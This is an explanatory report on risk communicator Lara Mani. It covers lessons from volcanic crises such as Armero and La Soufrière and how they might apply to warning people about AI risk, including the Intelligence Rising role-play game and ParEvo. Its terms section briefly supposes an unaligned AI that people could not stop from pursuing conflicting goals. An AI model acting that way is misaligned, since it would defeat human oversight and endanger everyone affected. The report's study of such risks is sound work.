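# Lara Mani on communicating existential risk, including AI risk

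## Lara Mani's work and her stated views on communicating extreme risks

Lara Mani is a volcanologist and risk-communication researcher at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). She studies how to communicate dangers that could harm people worldwide, and which approaches lead people to act. Most of her published work concerns volcanoes. She has also worked on communication about artificial intelligence (AI), though few of her views on that subject are in print.

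The astrophysicist Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn started CSER in 2012, according to Physics Today's *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats* (2026). Its researchers study several large dangers together because their effects overlap. CSER's director, S. M. Amadae, gives the example of food shortages, which could result from a volcanic eruption, climate change or a nuclear winter (the cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause after a nuclear war).

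### Terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which civilisation could not recover. *UNSW Sydney Lecture*, CSER's notice of a lecture by Mani, lists unaligned AI as an example, along with pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions. Unaligned AI means an AI system whose goals conflict with what people want. The fear is that people could not stop a capable enough system from pursuing those goals.

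A global catastrophic risk (GCR) is a risk of severe harm on a worldwide scale, whether or not humanity could recover. Rees told Physics Today that one of his worst nightmares is a breakdown of the global electricity and internet networks. That would be a global catastrophe even if engineers restored the networks a few years later. By these definitions, every existential risk is a GCR, but many GCRs are not existential. *The existential risk space of climate change* notes that the two terms can also be used as synonyms. The distinction still matters in warnings, because a writer who warns of extinction when the evidence supports a terrible but recoverable disaster misinforms the audience, even if the warning works.

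Risk communication is the exchange of information about a danger between experts, officials and the people affected, and the study of what makes that exchange effective. The exchange goes both ways, so farmers who tell a volcano observatory that they will not leave their animals behind take part as much as the scientists who issue the alert.

Framing is the choice of which aspects of a risk to stress, and it can change how people respond to the same facts. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid 2024 YR4 a chance of about 1.2% of hitting the Earth in 2032. The European Space Agency announced an "almost 99% chance of safely passing Earth". Mani (2025) shared that announcement on the social network Bluesky, but wrote instead of "a very small probability of striking Earth" and gave the 1.2% figure. Both versions describe the same odds, but the agency stressed the chance of a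 safe pass, while Mani gave the chance of an impact and softened it with "very small".

The way a risk is worded can change people's decisions. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a paper on how to judge structured arguments that an AI system is safe enough, cites a medical example: patients are more willing to take a drug when they hear it has a 90% chance of no side effects than when they hear it has a 10% chance of side effects. The paper recommends stating the chance of harm because the reassuring wording may lead people to take more risks.

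### Career and research programme

Mani took her doctorate in volcanic risk communication at the University of Plymouth, with a thesis on using video games to teach people about volcanic hazards. At CSER she extended her work on communication to global catastrophic risks. CSER's *Lara Mani* describes her research as a search for empirical evidence on which communication methods, tools and messages raise awareness of these risks among policymakers, civil society, industry and the public.

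The four audiences can do different things about a risk. A minister can fund a monitoring network, a company can withdraw a product, a charity can campaign, and a member of the public can vote or store water. A message that works on one audience may leave another with nothing to do, so a result from one may not hold for the others.

CSER describes the work as intended both to raise awareness of global risks and to gain "traction" for reducing and preventing them. These aims are easy to confuse. A workshop could leave participants better informed without changing any budgets, and a researcher who measured only awareness would count it as a success.

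Much of Mani's approach relies on participatory methods, such as role-play and scenario exercises, in which people work through a risk instead of only hearing about it. She has used role-playing games to raise awareness of AI safety and ethics, according to CSaP's *Lara Mani*, an older profile from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy. That profile lists her as a Research Associate; she later became a Senior Research Associate and is now an Assistant Research Professor, according to University of Cambridge's *Dr Lara Mani*. She also co-leads CSER's research group on systemic risk, the study of how a shock in one system spreads to others, and co-founded the Global Volcano Risk Alliance, a non-profit that works on monitoring and preparedness for eruptions with worldwide effects.

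### The 2023 interview

The main printed source for Mani's general views is an interview by the journalist Richard Sergay, released on 6 June 2023 by Stories of Impact (2023), a podcast of the Templeton World Charity Foundation. Mani appeared with Rees and Paul Ingram, a CSER researcher who specialises in nuclear war. Nine days later the foundation's staff published a list of takeaways, Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Existential Risk with Lord Martin Rees* (2023). They quote Mani directly for some of her views but paraphrase her points about distance and about where to begin, so the wording of those points may not be hers.

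Mani argued that widespread concern and action on climate change are hard to get because many people do not feel its immediate consequences and see it as a remote problem that does not affect them. Psychologists call this psychological distance. A danger can seem remote because it lies in the future, would happen somewhere else or to other people, or seems unlikely.

A communicator who takes the point seriously has to connect a global risk to the audience's own life. Mani did something like this in December 2024, after storm damage had closed Holyhead, one of Britain's busiest ports, until at least mid-January. She shared the BBC's report on Bluesky as "further evidence of the UK's lack of preparedness for more extreme risks". A British reader can picture a closed port much more easily than a failure of world trade. The technique requires a small event that resembles the large one, and for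 some risks there may not be one.

Mani called it "a very complex issue" to get people to take risks seriously and to "switch from that kind of extrinsic motivations to intrinsic motivations". Extrinsic motivation comes from outside a person, such as from a reward, a penalty or an order, while intrinsic motivation comes from finding something worth doing in itself. For example, an official who writes a pandemic plan because an auditor will ask for it may stop updating it once the auditor stops asking, but an official who thinks the plan matters will probably keep it up to date.

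Psychologists who use these terms strictly would object slightly, because they reserve "intrinsic" for activities that people find interesting or enjoyable, and planning for mass death is rarely either. Mani probably meant something closer to a value that a person has come to hold as their own. In practice, following the principle means connecting a risk with things the audience already cares about and relying less on rules and incentives. Mani did not claim that this was easy, and Templeton World Charity Foundation reports no method from her for doing it.

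The foundation paraphrases the first pathway as building awareness, "especially at a governance and policy level". Rees agreed and added that the cause needs charismatic influences. For a communicator, this means starting with the people who set budgets and write rules, for example by briefing a parliamentary committee or running an exercise for a ministry. Some CSER researchers work inside government agencies, where, according to Physics Today, they pass on findings about arms control and online regulation.

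This advice is in some tension with the point about distance. Most people have heard of climate change, so if they still do not act because it feels remote, more awareness may not be what they lack. The best case for beginning with policymakers is that a government can pay for preparedness before every citizen feels the danger, and that planning for remote dangers is part of an official's job. That seems right, but it assumes that officials who learn about a risk will accept it.

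In *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed people involved in governing emerging technologies, including civil servants working for the UK government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission. Two of the four main themes they found were scepticism and governance outside government. They concluded that a wide range of people and bodies have a part in the work, including below the national level. A communicator who wants to reach "the policy level" therefore needs to reach more than the central ministries, and should expect to argue as well as inform.

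Mani also told Sergay that she sees a moral imperative in making sure that people "even just think about existential risks". This is a modest demand, since people can think about the risks while doubting that any particular catastrophe is likely. Rees went further, calling it an ethical imperative to try to minimise the risks. Mani's view gives communicators a reason to appeal to duty as well as self-interest, which fits her preference for motives that come from the person.

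In mid-2023 Mani said, "I'm pretty hopeful that we're on a positive track," because the COVID pandemic and the war in Ukraine had prompted some of these discussions and the public was getting better at understanding the risks. The foundation gives no figures from her to support this judgement. She was commenting on how things were going, not on whether hopeful messages work better than frightening ones. Despite this optimism, in January 2025 she shared the announcement that the Doomsday Clock, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*' symbolic measure of how near humanity is to catastrophe, stood at 89 seconds to midnight, and remarked that it had never been closer.

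The foundation's staff credit the interview's remarks on AI to the other two guests, Ingram and Rees. Ingram talked about the speed of progress and about deepfakes (fabricated audio, images and video). Rees warned against handing decisions about people to machines whose inner workings nobody fully understands.

### Testing messages instead of guessing

Mani's research programme also implies that communicators should test their methods rather than trust their intuition about them. This principle comes from descriptions of her work, not from an interview. CSER has said that she looks for empirical evidence, and it wrote in *Georgiana Gilgallon* that Mani was building an evidence base for communication techniques in the context of global risk. Gilgallon, then communications director of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from powerful technologies, was to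 work closely with her as a visiting researcher.

To test a message, the communicator has to decide beforehand whether it should change people's knowledge, concern, support for a policy, or behaviour. They then measure that outcome before and after people see the message, preferably comparing them with a similar group who see a different message or none. Measuring again some weeks later would show whether any change lasted.

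Other researchers have begun to do parts of this for AI. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, gave identical surveys to the audience before and after a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote. They could match both sets of answers for 89 people. Attendees estimated the probability that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment, and said how confident they were in that estimate and how high a global priority the issue should be. This design can detect changes in attendees' views during the event, but it cannot show how the same talk would affect people who would never have come, or whether the changes last.

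*AI risk communication for public mobilization*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, compared messages on several themes among 1,063 respondents. Existential risk came last in every demographic group.

### The podcasts of 2020 and 2025, and the Joining Forces network

Mani's longest known conversation on the subject is 21st Talks' *Communicating Existential Threats with Dr. Lara Mani* (12 October 2020), in which she talks with the host, Coleman Snell, for 83 minutes.

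The published description lists the topics as how to convey facts about climate change, AI and volcanic eruptions so that people act, and how to reach the public, politicians and business people. It shows that she was publicly discussing how to communicate AI risk by the autumn of 2020, but it does not summarise her answers, so it cannot support claims about what she recommended.

Mani's 2025 podcast appearance had less to do with AI. Jane Kinninmont, co-host of *Disorder*, interviewed her and two others at a symposium earlier that summer for *Are we prepared for global disasters?*, an episode released on 26 August. Kinninmont's co-host describes a discussion of disaster risk, the treaties and international bodies that deal with it, and the need for global coordination (Pack, 2025). In a post that Mani shared, Kinninmont said the subject was reducing the risks of disasters, from major eruptions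 to disruption of food supplies, by first understanding how global risks connect. Neither host's summary mentions AI or describes an argument by Mani about communication.

Since those two recordings, Mani's most visible work on communication in general has been to help organise Joining Forces, a network for sharing experience in communicating risk to the public and to decision-makers. The Institute for the Public Understanding of Risk (IPUR) at the National University of Singapore announced the network in *New Joining Forces network sets out to grow Risk know-how worldwide* (2025). IPUR set it up with CSER and Sense about Science, a London charity that promotes the use of evidence in public life. Mani convenes the network with Olivia Jensen of IPUR and David Reid of the Lloyd's Register Foundation. They launched it in Stavanger, Norway, on 17 June 2025, during a conference on safety and risk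 analysis.

Membership is open to anyone who wants to improve how people communicate risk, and the organisers asked members to help set the agenda. One possible project was a conference for practitioners and academics. The day after the launch, Mani wrote that the aim was to build a community across domains and sectors and to share best practice. The plan rests on the assumption that practice in one field can help in another, which is plausible for explaining uncertainty, for example, but much less certain for advice that depends on the hazard.

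Her publications are of limited help in checking that assumption. None of the seven selected works on her CSER profile is about AI, and only one is about communication. It evaluates the campaign that scientists ran during the 2020–2021 eruption of La Soufrière, on the Caribbean island of St Vincent.

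## What volcanic crises teach about warning people

### Armero, 1985

When Nevado del Ruiz, a volcano in the Colombian Andes, erupted on 13 November 1985, lahars (fast flows of water, mud and volcanic debris) destroyed the town of Armero. Fearnley, Winson and colleagues (2017), in *Volcano Crisis Communication*, put the death toll at over 23,000. Flórez and Garzón (2021), in the geoscience magazine Eos, give more than 25,000, in a town of 30,000 people.

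Marta Calvache, who later became technical director of the Colombian Geological Service, was studying the volcano a month before the eruption. She and her colleagues had sent the Colombian congress a report describing its history and warning that an eruption was likely within months or years. The forecast was right but hard to act on, because officials can't keep a town evacuated for years.

Residents heard something much less alarming. Eos quotes two survivors from a documentary by Rubén Mendoza. Gabrielina Ferruccio remembered going to church for advice when ash began to fall, and the priest telling her to enjoy the show. Edilma Loiza remembered a fire truck driving through the town at 6 p.m., five hours before the lahars came, with a message for everybody to stay at home and not to panic.

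Fearnley and colleagues explain the failure somewhat differently. They write that the science and technology were adequate, an alert went out in time, and a large effort had been made to educate people about the risks, but local authorities and communities did not act. They report a belief among specialists that residents underestimated the danger because they had not understood the technical terms in the education campaigns. This explanation is plausible, but it is a reconstruction, and most of the residents it describes died.

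If residents of Armero misunderstood a warning, scientists need better words. But if Loiza's memory is accurate, people who stayed indoors were following instructions, and the failure lay between the scientists and the officials who gave the orders. Both probably happened. Diego Gómez, a volcanologist at the Geological Service, told Eos that in 1985 Colombia had no institution in charge of volcanoes, so it was nobody's job to turn a forecast into an order to leave.

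Nevado del Ruiz erupted again in 1989. A new monitoring station detected the rise in earthquakes, the geological service issued daily updates, and on 30 August it told local people to evacuate because an eruption was imminent. Nobody died. Communication had improved, but foreign aid had also paid for observatories, and people living below the volcano now knew what had happened to Armero.

### Progress and difficulties since Armero

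In *Lessons from 40 years of communicating volcanic risk during crises* (2025), Mani, Barclay and colleagues wrote that risk communication has become central to managing volcanic crises since the disaster. They judged that effective tools and programmes now exist but that considerable challenges remain. *Nature Geoscience* published their four-page comment six days before the disaster's fortieth anniversary. Mani led a team of eight authors, including Carina Fearnley, who had surveyed much of the same history in 2017.

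That earlier survey lists several successes. At Pinatubo in the Philippines in 1991, scientists used daily alerts and a video of volcanic hazards, and evacuations saved tens of thousands of lives. At Huila in Colombia in 2006–2007, warnings saved hundreds of people from lahars, the same hazard that destroyed Armero. At Merapi in Indonesia in 2010, preparation and practice saved thousands, although the crisis developed quickly. All these numbers are estimates, because nobody can observe how many people would have died without the evacuations. They also reflect the effect of the whole response, not just the messages.

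Some difficulties have little to do with wording. Eruptions can last for months, and people grow tired of shelters. A global survey in *Livelihoods, wellbeing and the risk to life during volcanic eruptions* found that 63% of deaths caused directly by eruptions happen after the first week of activity. More than 44% of those deaths are of people who went back into a zone the authorities had already marked as highly dangerous. Many of them must have known the danger. A farmer who returns to feed cattle needs fodder or somewhere to keep the animals more than another warning.

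A warning can also harm the people it is meant to protect. After the Galeras volcano became active in 2004, the Colombian authorities designated the community of Mapachico a risk zone. Lucio Figuero, an Indigenous leader there, told Eos that building and investment stopped and that land lost so much value that residents could not afford to move elsewhere. The Constitutional Court later ruled that families had a right to resettlement, but almost ten years after the ruling they were still waiting for a new hazard map. People in that position may resist a hazard map even when they fully understand it.

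In *When evacuation becomes a disaster*, Maombi, Lunanga and colleagues use survey data to study the 2021 eruption near Goma, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. They argue that households have to rely on their own judgement and resources where limited state capacity weakens early warning and evacuation planning.

### A video game about an eruption

Mani was working on St Vincent more than five years before La Soufrière began its latest eruption. The volcano killed over 1,500 people in 1902. Its 1979 eruption killed nobody but drove 20,000 people from their homes, some for as long as four months. By the time of Mani's study, over half the islanders were under 35, and few of them could remember an eruption. In *Using video games for volcanic hazard education and communication*, Mani, Cole and Stewart (2016) tested whether a purpose-built game could teach people what another eruption might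 do.

The team held focus groups in two villages near the volcano, where residents asked for the game to include the island's past eruptions. In the finished version, players find their own village on a model of the island and lay the official hazard map over it. They watch reconstructions of the 1902 and 1979 eruptions, then learn about ash fall, lahars and pyroclastic flows, which are fast currents of hot gas and rock. A quiz at the end gives feedback on wrong answers.

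The researchers tried the game on St Vincent between March and May 2015. The participants were 126 pupils, mostly aged 14 or 15, and 25 adults. Everyone answered 12 open questions before the session and slightly reworded versions of them immediately afterwards. One group of eight pupils heard a talk by the volcano's monitoring scientists instead of playing.

Besides the rise in scores, the team calculated each person's learning gain, which allows for the fact that people who start with high marks have less room to improve:

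learning gain = (second score − first score) ÷ (100 − first score)

A pupil who went from 10% to 19%, for example, would have a gain of 9 ÷ 90, or 0.10.

| Group | Usable results | Average rise in score | Average learning gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pupils who played the game | 65 | 8.3% | 0.09 |
| Adults who played the game | 23 | 9.3% | 0.11 |
| Pupils who only heard the talk | 8 | 10.9% | 0.12 |

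Most players knew a little more after the session. The eight pupils who only heard the talk, all from one session, improved slightly more, but they are too few to show that talks work better. Some of the 65 pupils who played had also heard the talk, so their improvement does not measure the effect of the game alone. The adults had no comparison group. A talk is far cheaper, since a team of developers needed a year to build the game.

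The researchers reported other problems. They discarded over a quarter of the data because of cheating, mainly by pupils who copied from a neighbour or looked up the answers online. Because the second quiz came straight after the session, it could not show how much people would remember a year later. The researchers called their findings preliminary. Mani completed her doctorate on the work in 2018.

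A larger difficulty is that people who understand volcanic hazards do not necessarily prepare for them. Mani and colleagues cite earlier research in which better-educated communities did not prepare more for disasters, and some prepared less after an education programme. They also describe residents who see little reason to prepare because they expect scientists to warn them in time. The pupils in the study were about twenty when La Soufrière exploded, but nobody can tell from their quiz scores whether the game or the talk helped any of them to leave.

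### La Soufrière, 2020–2021

Satellite data showed a hot spot in the crater of La Soufrière, on St Vincent, on 27 December 2020, and two days later a local team found a new lava dome there. The island's emergency agency raised the alert level from green to orange. For the next three months, lava flowed without exploding (Robertson, Barclay and colleagues, 2023, *An overview of the eruption of La Soufrière Volcano, St Vincent 2020–21*).

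The Seismic Research Centre of the University of the West Indies monitors the volcano and advises the government. At the start it had one working seismic station, about 9 km from the summit, and its staff had to rebuild the network while explaining the eruption to the public. The alert table made this harder because its designers had expected unrest to lead to an explosive eruption and had not planned for months of slow lava.

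COVID-19 restrictions ruled out much of the centre's usual face-to-face work. Its scientists gave daily radio briefings in early January and three a week in February. They and the emergency agency also used television, Facebook and WhatsApp, and teams with loudspeakers drove through the villages nearest the volcano.

In the early hours of 8 April 2021, the instruments began recording tremor, a continuous shaking that can precede an explosion. The scientists tripled their estimate of the probability of an explosive eruption, to about 60%. The government declared a disaster alert at 1 p.m., and the prime minister ordered an evacuation at 4 p.m. The first explosion came at about 8:40 the next morning, less than 17 hours after the order, and at least 31 more followed over the next two weeks. About 16,000 people left the north of the island, and the eruption killed nobody.

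*Stories of Soufrière*, a collection of residents' accounts from early 2024, includes people who stayed at home despite the order and watched the explosions.

### The evaluation of the campaign

In August 2021, before evacuees began to return home, the centre surveyed people in St Vincent about its communications. Noel (2021) reported in *The University of the West Indies Seismic Research Centre is conducting a survey here in SVG* that the centre was working with the University of Cambridge. Local partners and community leaders supported the research team, according to CSER's *Lara Mani awarded Runner-up in the Vice-Chancellor's Research Impact and Engagement Awards* (2022).

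Mani and four co-authors published the results in *Evaluating crisis communications campaign during 2020–21 eruption La Soufriere St Vincent* (2023). They examined how well the campaign had engaged communities and officials with relevant information, and what the centre could improve. Radio was the most important way of reaching the island as a whole, but in the communities most exposed to the volcano, information passed from person to person mattered more. The Red Cross and village disaster groups were instrumental in getting information to vulnerable people and coordinating the evacuation.

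The organisers tried to include everyone, but in the authors' judgement the campaign probably missed many of the more vulnerable residents: elderly people, children, people who read poorly and people with little internet access. This suggests that a campaign can reach a large audience and still miss the people who most need help to leave.

Staff of the centre that ran the campaign helped write the evaluation. They knew the island and the campaign's aims, and they were willing to report its gaps, but an outside team would have had less reason to judge it kindly. The survey also relied on what people remembered four months after the explosions.

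Nobody died, but that alone does not show that the messages worked. In Jamaica Observer's *Volcano work earns UWI Seismic Research Centre global award* (2022), Jenni Barclay, a volcanologist who has worked closely with the centre's scientists, credits its monitoring and its "inventive and empathetic approaches to communication" with helping people move quickly from advice to action on 8 April. This is her opinion, though it carries weight because she knows the case well.

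Several other things could explain the outcome. People had three months' notice, and villagers felt some of the earthquakes on 5 April. Older residents remembered the 1979 eruption. The island already had a hazard map, a national emergency plan and a yearly Volcano Awareness Week, all of which Mani and colleagues had described in their video-game study. The prime minister also gave an order, which is stronger than advice. The timing was fortunate too, because the same messages might have had a much worse result if the first explosion had come during the evening of 8 April.

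To isolate the effect of the messages, researchers would have to compare households that faced similar danger but received different information, and record when each one left. Mani's evaluation covered only how well the campaign reached and engaged people, and its findings are most useful for choosing channels.

### Practical lessons

The best-measured lesson from St Vincent is to use broadcasts to reach the whole population and local people to reach those in most danger. Unlike a radio presenter, a health worker or Red Cross volunteer can check whether a neighbour has understood and has a way to leave. The evidence comes from one island during a pandemic, when public meetings were difficult, so radio may matter less in other crises. The finding about personal contact is more striking because pandemic restrictions made such contact harder.

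Survey evidence also supports answering practical questions early. Robertson and colleagues summarise a study by Ferdinand and Badenock in which residents of the two most dangerous zones said they were willing to evacuate if they had the information they needed beforehand. They worried about the safety of their houses, land and animals, and about whether they would have food and somewhere to stay. Stated intentions are weaker evidence than behaviour, but the global record of deaths among people who return to danger zones supports the same conclusion. Officials should therefore arrange shelter for people and care for their livestock before ordering an evacuation, and describe these arrangements in the warning.

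The advice to build trust before a crisis rests mainly on professional judgement. Robertson and colleagues credit years of contact between scientists, officials and communities with making the response possible. According to *More than a warning*, the centre's outreach programme has spent some 20 years teaching people in the Eastern Caribbean about geological hazards in quiet periods and helping scientists communicate during emergencies. In Long Valley, California, leaked news of volcanic unrest in the early 1980s eroded trust between residents and scientists. These examples make the advice credible, but nobody has measured how much prior trust in scientists speeds up an evacuation.

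The evidence for clear pictures is better than the evidence for plain terms, which rests largely on the specialists' explanation of Armero. Mani and colleagues describe a study on the island of Montserrat in which residents located themselves slightly better on three-dimensional maps than on flat ones. Aerial photographs helped them most in understanding how the land affects the hazard. In a study of lahars at Mount Hood, in Oregon, most participants preferred three-dimensional maps, which helped them choose better evacuation routes. A communicator can easily run the same kind of test before printing a map, though neither result shows that people will leave sooner in a real eruption.

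Experienced officials also advise telling people exactly what to do. In *On message*, an article from the United Nations disaster-reduction office (UNDRR), a regional disaster official named Grosvenor says an effective warning reaches the people who most need it, in a form they can interpret, when they have "the ability to take the right action". This too is professional judgement, and Armero shows why the last part matters. The message from the fire truck was clear, but people who followed it stayed in the path of the lahars.

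## Applying the lessons to AI, and where the comparison fails

Volcanologists can show people film of past eruptions and a map of where the next one might reach. There is no film of an AI catastrophe, and one reason to use role-play is that it at least lets participants work through an imagined one. Mani's work on AI safety includes role-playing games, probably among them Intelligence Rising, a simulation of a race to build advanced AI, though her profile at Lucy Cavendish College, Cambridge, does not name the games. The profile also lists scenario exercises on possible futures in biosecurity.

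### How Intelligence Rising works

Shahar Avin, a CSER researcher, conceived the game after visiting Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2017. There he joined a three-person role-play about AI that "did not end well", according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*. Four to twelve people usually play for about four hours, in teams representing governments and technology companies. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes an early version with eight roles: the presidents and defence chiefs of the United States and China, and the chief executives and AI laboratory heads of Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Tencent.

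The teams' goals conflict. For example, a company that wants to release a product first may face a government that wants to inspect it. Each turn stands for two years, and a game often covers 10 to 14 years. According to *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025), each turn a team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be anything the players think of, and divides its research effort among AI projects. A "technology tree" shows which advances depend on earlier ones. The game also tracks each team's budget and its soft, hard and cyber power. Later versions added conditions for a team to win and for everybody to lose.

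Each team commits to its actions before learning what the others have chosen. A facilitator then decides what happens and narrates the result, but tells the outcome of a secret action only to the team that took it. Under the rules, the facilitator uses their own judgement to decide a great deal, including how safe an advanced AI system turns out to be.

The game usually ends when somebody develops radically transformative AI, meaning technology that changes most important aspects of life in practically irreversible ways. CSER's first stated purpose for the game is to make such technology and its risks "feel more plausible", especially to policy teams in governments and companies and to students of AI governance.

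Afterwards the facilitator reveals the secrets, and the players discuss what surprised them. One early game ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1%, and a universal basic income and other services kept the population mostly content. Someone had also built artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human abilities across most tasks. Sources in the story were between 25% and 75% confident that it was safe.

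### An illustrative turn

This invented turn, covering 2029 and 2030, follows the rules and uses kinds of action that players have tried. The American and Chinese teams each use one policy action on a public agreement to test AI systems for safety. The Americans use their other action to subsidise chip factories, and the Chinese secretly try to steal Alphabet's research. Alphabet announces a safety board but puts all its research effort into reaching the next level of the technology tree. Tencent offers Alphabet's best researchers higher salaries.

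The facilitator considers China's cyber power, rules that the theft partly succeeds, and tells only the Chinese team. Alphabet reaches the next level. Its new system makes convincing fake news cheap to produce, and the teams must decide next turn whether to spend an action on that problem. A few researchers move to Tencent.

By the end of 2030, the public has seen a treaty and a new safety board. In private, both countries are closer to a very powerful system, and no team has spent anything on making it safe. Each choice made sense for the player's role, so players can experience how a race gets worse without anyone wanting it to. A lecture can explain this, but the audience does not have to make the choices.

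### Mani's part and the lessons from 43 games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues name Mani among the contributors to the online version of the role-play, which the team built during the pandemic with added expertise in risk communication and game design. They do not describe what she contributed, and she was not one of the three facilitators whose experience they report. Their preprint, *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), lists her in its references as first author of a forthcoming evaluation of the role-play's effectiveness.

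Between September 2020 and July 2024, the three facilitators ran 43 games, almost 200 hours of play. A colleague who had not facilitated any of the games led a structured exercise to collect the facilitators' reflections. The facilitators had filled in record forms for only 17 games, so much of the material comes from memory.

In most games, companies made progress faster than governments could plan for it, and governments tended to make policy in response to problems instead of anticipating them. Technology firms generally raced each other, and often stressed safety to governments while neglecting it internally, according to findings quoted in Axios' *Seeing the future of AI*. Games often ended better when states cooperated or when players paused development before AGI, though the facilitators thought a pause was perhaps less realistic.

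These patterns are weak evidence about the real world because the designers built some of them in. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that they designed the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early. They also acknowledge that facilitators who helped design the game can steer its stories.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues label their account of the game's effects on players as facilitators' impressions. The facilitators believed that the game can greatly change players' beliefs, and that it often conveys the possible speed of AI-driven change better than abstract discussion does. Players worried mostly about privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms in the first turns, and about catastrophes later. The shift could reflect learning, but the technology in the game also becomes more dangerous as play goes on, so even players who had learned nothing would have had more catastrophes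 to talk about.

In at least 25 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. The five conference games took place at events of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members already take AI risk seriously. The list of client types includes AI companies, insurers, think tanks and university courses, but not governments. In 2025 Gruetzemacher told Axios that he would like to take the game to Washington. The lack of evidence from governments is the largest gap for anyone who follows Mani's advice to begin with policymakers.

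Surveys could settle part of the question. CSER said the organisers surveyed participants before and after the game and would publish the results shortly. In 2025, Gruetzemacher and colleagues described a study using surveys and interviews as still under way. The team does not appear to have published the survey results or the study, so there is no public figure for how much the game changes participants' views.

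The Harvard survey by Kestin and Soares shows why such a figure would help. Attendees' average estimate of the risk from AI was 6 percentage points higher after the event. Of the 89 people with matched answers, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it. An organiser who only chatted with people at the door might well have remembered the 29 and missed that most estimates had not changed. Estimates rose more among people who had known less about the subject, which suggests that a game played mainly by specialists may change fewer minds.

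Role-play is better supported as a way to forecast decisions. Avin and colleagues cite research by Green, Graefe and Armstrong in which both experts and novices predicted the outcomes of conflicts badly when they imagined themselves in the other side's position. People who acted out the roles together predicted them much better. This supports using a game to explore what rivals might do, but it does not show that playing one makes people take a risk seriously.

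### ParEvo

Mani has also worked with ParEvo, a web application in which a group writes several versions of the future at once. Evaluation consultant Rick Davies developed it. A facilitator supplies an opening paragraph, and each participant anonymously adds a paragraph about what happens next. Everybody then reads the new paragraphs and chooses one to continue. A storyline branches when several people continue the same paragraph, and ends when nobody continues it. At the end, participants pick the storylines they consider most and least likely, and most and least desirable.

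After a small internal trial, Mani and her CSER colleague Tom Hobson ran the centre's first full exercise in late 2021, on the governance of biological research. Hobson recruited 11 international experts. Davies, Hobson and colleagues (2023), in *ParEvo*, write that Mani was interested in how the method compared with games, particularly Intelligence Rising. She does not appear to have published the comparison.

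Mani co-wrote a chapter on the results (Davies, Beard and colleagues, 2024) in *Enabling the Participatory Exploration of Alternative Futures With ParEvo*. Over eight rounds, the experts made 93% of the 88 expected contributions, and on average they rated their enjoyment above the midpoint of the scale. Eleven storylines survived, and the experts made contradictory judgements of three, mostly about desirability. Some chose as the best future a storyline that others chose as the worst. In a second exercise, with ten researchers, most of them early-career, the contradictions were mostly about likelihood.

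The trial shows that busy experts will finish such an exercise and that it brings out their disagreements. The chapter offers no evidence that the exercise changed what they did later. CSER also warns that taking part can be stressful and time-consuming.

For AI, the two methods have different uses. Intelligence Rising makes players act under pressure, but it produces one story, which depends heavily on the facilitator. ParEvo is less dramatic, but it gives participants many possible futures, which makes it harder to mistake any one of them for a forecast.

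### Which volcanic lessons carry over

Mani does not appear to have published a comparison between volcanic risk and AI risk, so the comparison below is this report's analysis, not hers.

Trust probably matters as much for AI as for volcanoes, because most people cannot check claims about AI systems or magma themselves. But people on St Vincent could turn to one scientific centre that they already knew, and no comparable institution exists for AI. Communicators can still build relationships with officials and community groups before an emergency, as the centre did.

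The lesson about using plain terms also applies to AI, though plain terms are harder to find. A film can show what the unfamiliar word "lahar" means in ten seconds, but specialists define "AGI" in different ways. Replacing "AGI" with "an AI that can do most office jobs without supervision" makes a claim clearer and usefully requires the speaker to decide what the claim is.

Pictures are more of a problem, because the volcanic studies tested maps and there is no map of where an AI failure would do its damage. Avin (2024) notes in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* that films and books tend to give AI a robot body, which can distract people from less tangible systems such as algorithms and networks. A robot on a poster may therefore draw attention to the wrong danger.

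Rehearsal carries over to AI best for people who would have real decisions to make. A family practising an evacuation rehearses its own part in an emergency, whereas a student playing the president of China rehearses someone else's. An adviser to a technology minister comes much closer to rehearsing their own part. Governments and AI companies could also rehearse narrower events, such as the discovery that a rival has stolen a model, and then check whether their staff know whom to call.

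Involving the audience needs to serve a different purpose for AI than for volcanoes. Villagers near La Soufrière knew which neighbours could not walk and who would refuse to leave a cow behind. Most people have no comparable knowledge of AI laboratories, but they know how AI affects their work and which risks they would accept for which benefits, so communicators should ask about those things. Evidence from Intelligence Rising does not show how to do this with the general public, because its players have tended to be young, educated and affluent people from Europe and North America.

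### Where AI differs

Mani's video game could reconstruct real eruptions. The worst outcomes feared from AI have no agreed precedent, so communicators must rely on arguments, analogies and scenarios. A vivid scenario can make an unfamiliar danger imaginable, which is the purpose of Intelligence Rising, but it can also make one story seem more probable than the evidence justifies. Avin warns that utopian and dystopian extremes can take up all the attention and leave the futures between them unexplored. A sensible precaution is to present several scenarios, including some that go well, and to say which parts are invented.

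Volcanologists are often uncertain, but they have instruments and a long record of other eruptions. In 2020 Avin and colleagues wrote that AI researchers had no consensus on what AI's long-term effects would be or when they would occur. Gruetzemacher and colleagues later described a growing consensus that developers must solve alignment (reliably giving AI systems appropriate values) before they deploy radically transformative AI. People can agree on that and still disagree about how likely a catastrophe is.

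Disagreement among experts can paralyse an audience, and Avin adds that others can exploit this. Hiding the disagreement would be worse, because listeners will soon meet an expert who says the opposite. Explaining what the experts disagree about is better. Two researchers may give very different odds of extinction but both want independent testing, and an official can act on that shared recommendation without deciding whose odds are right.

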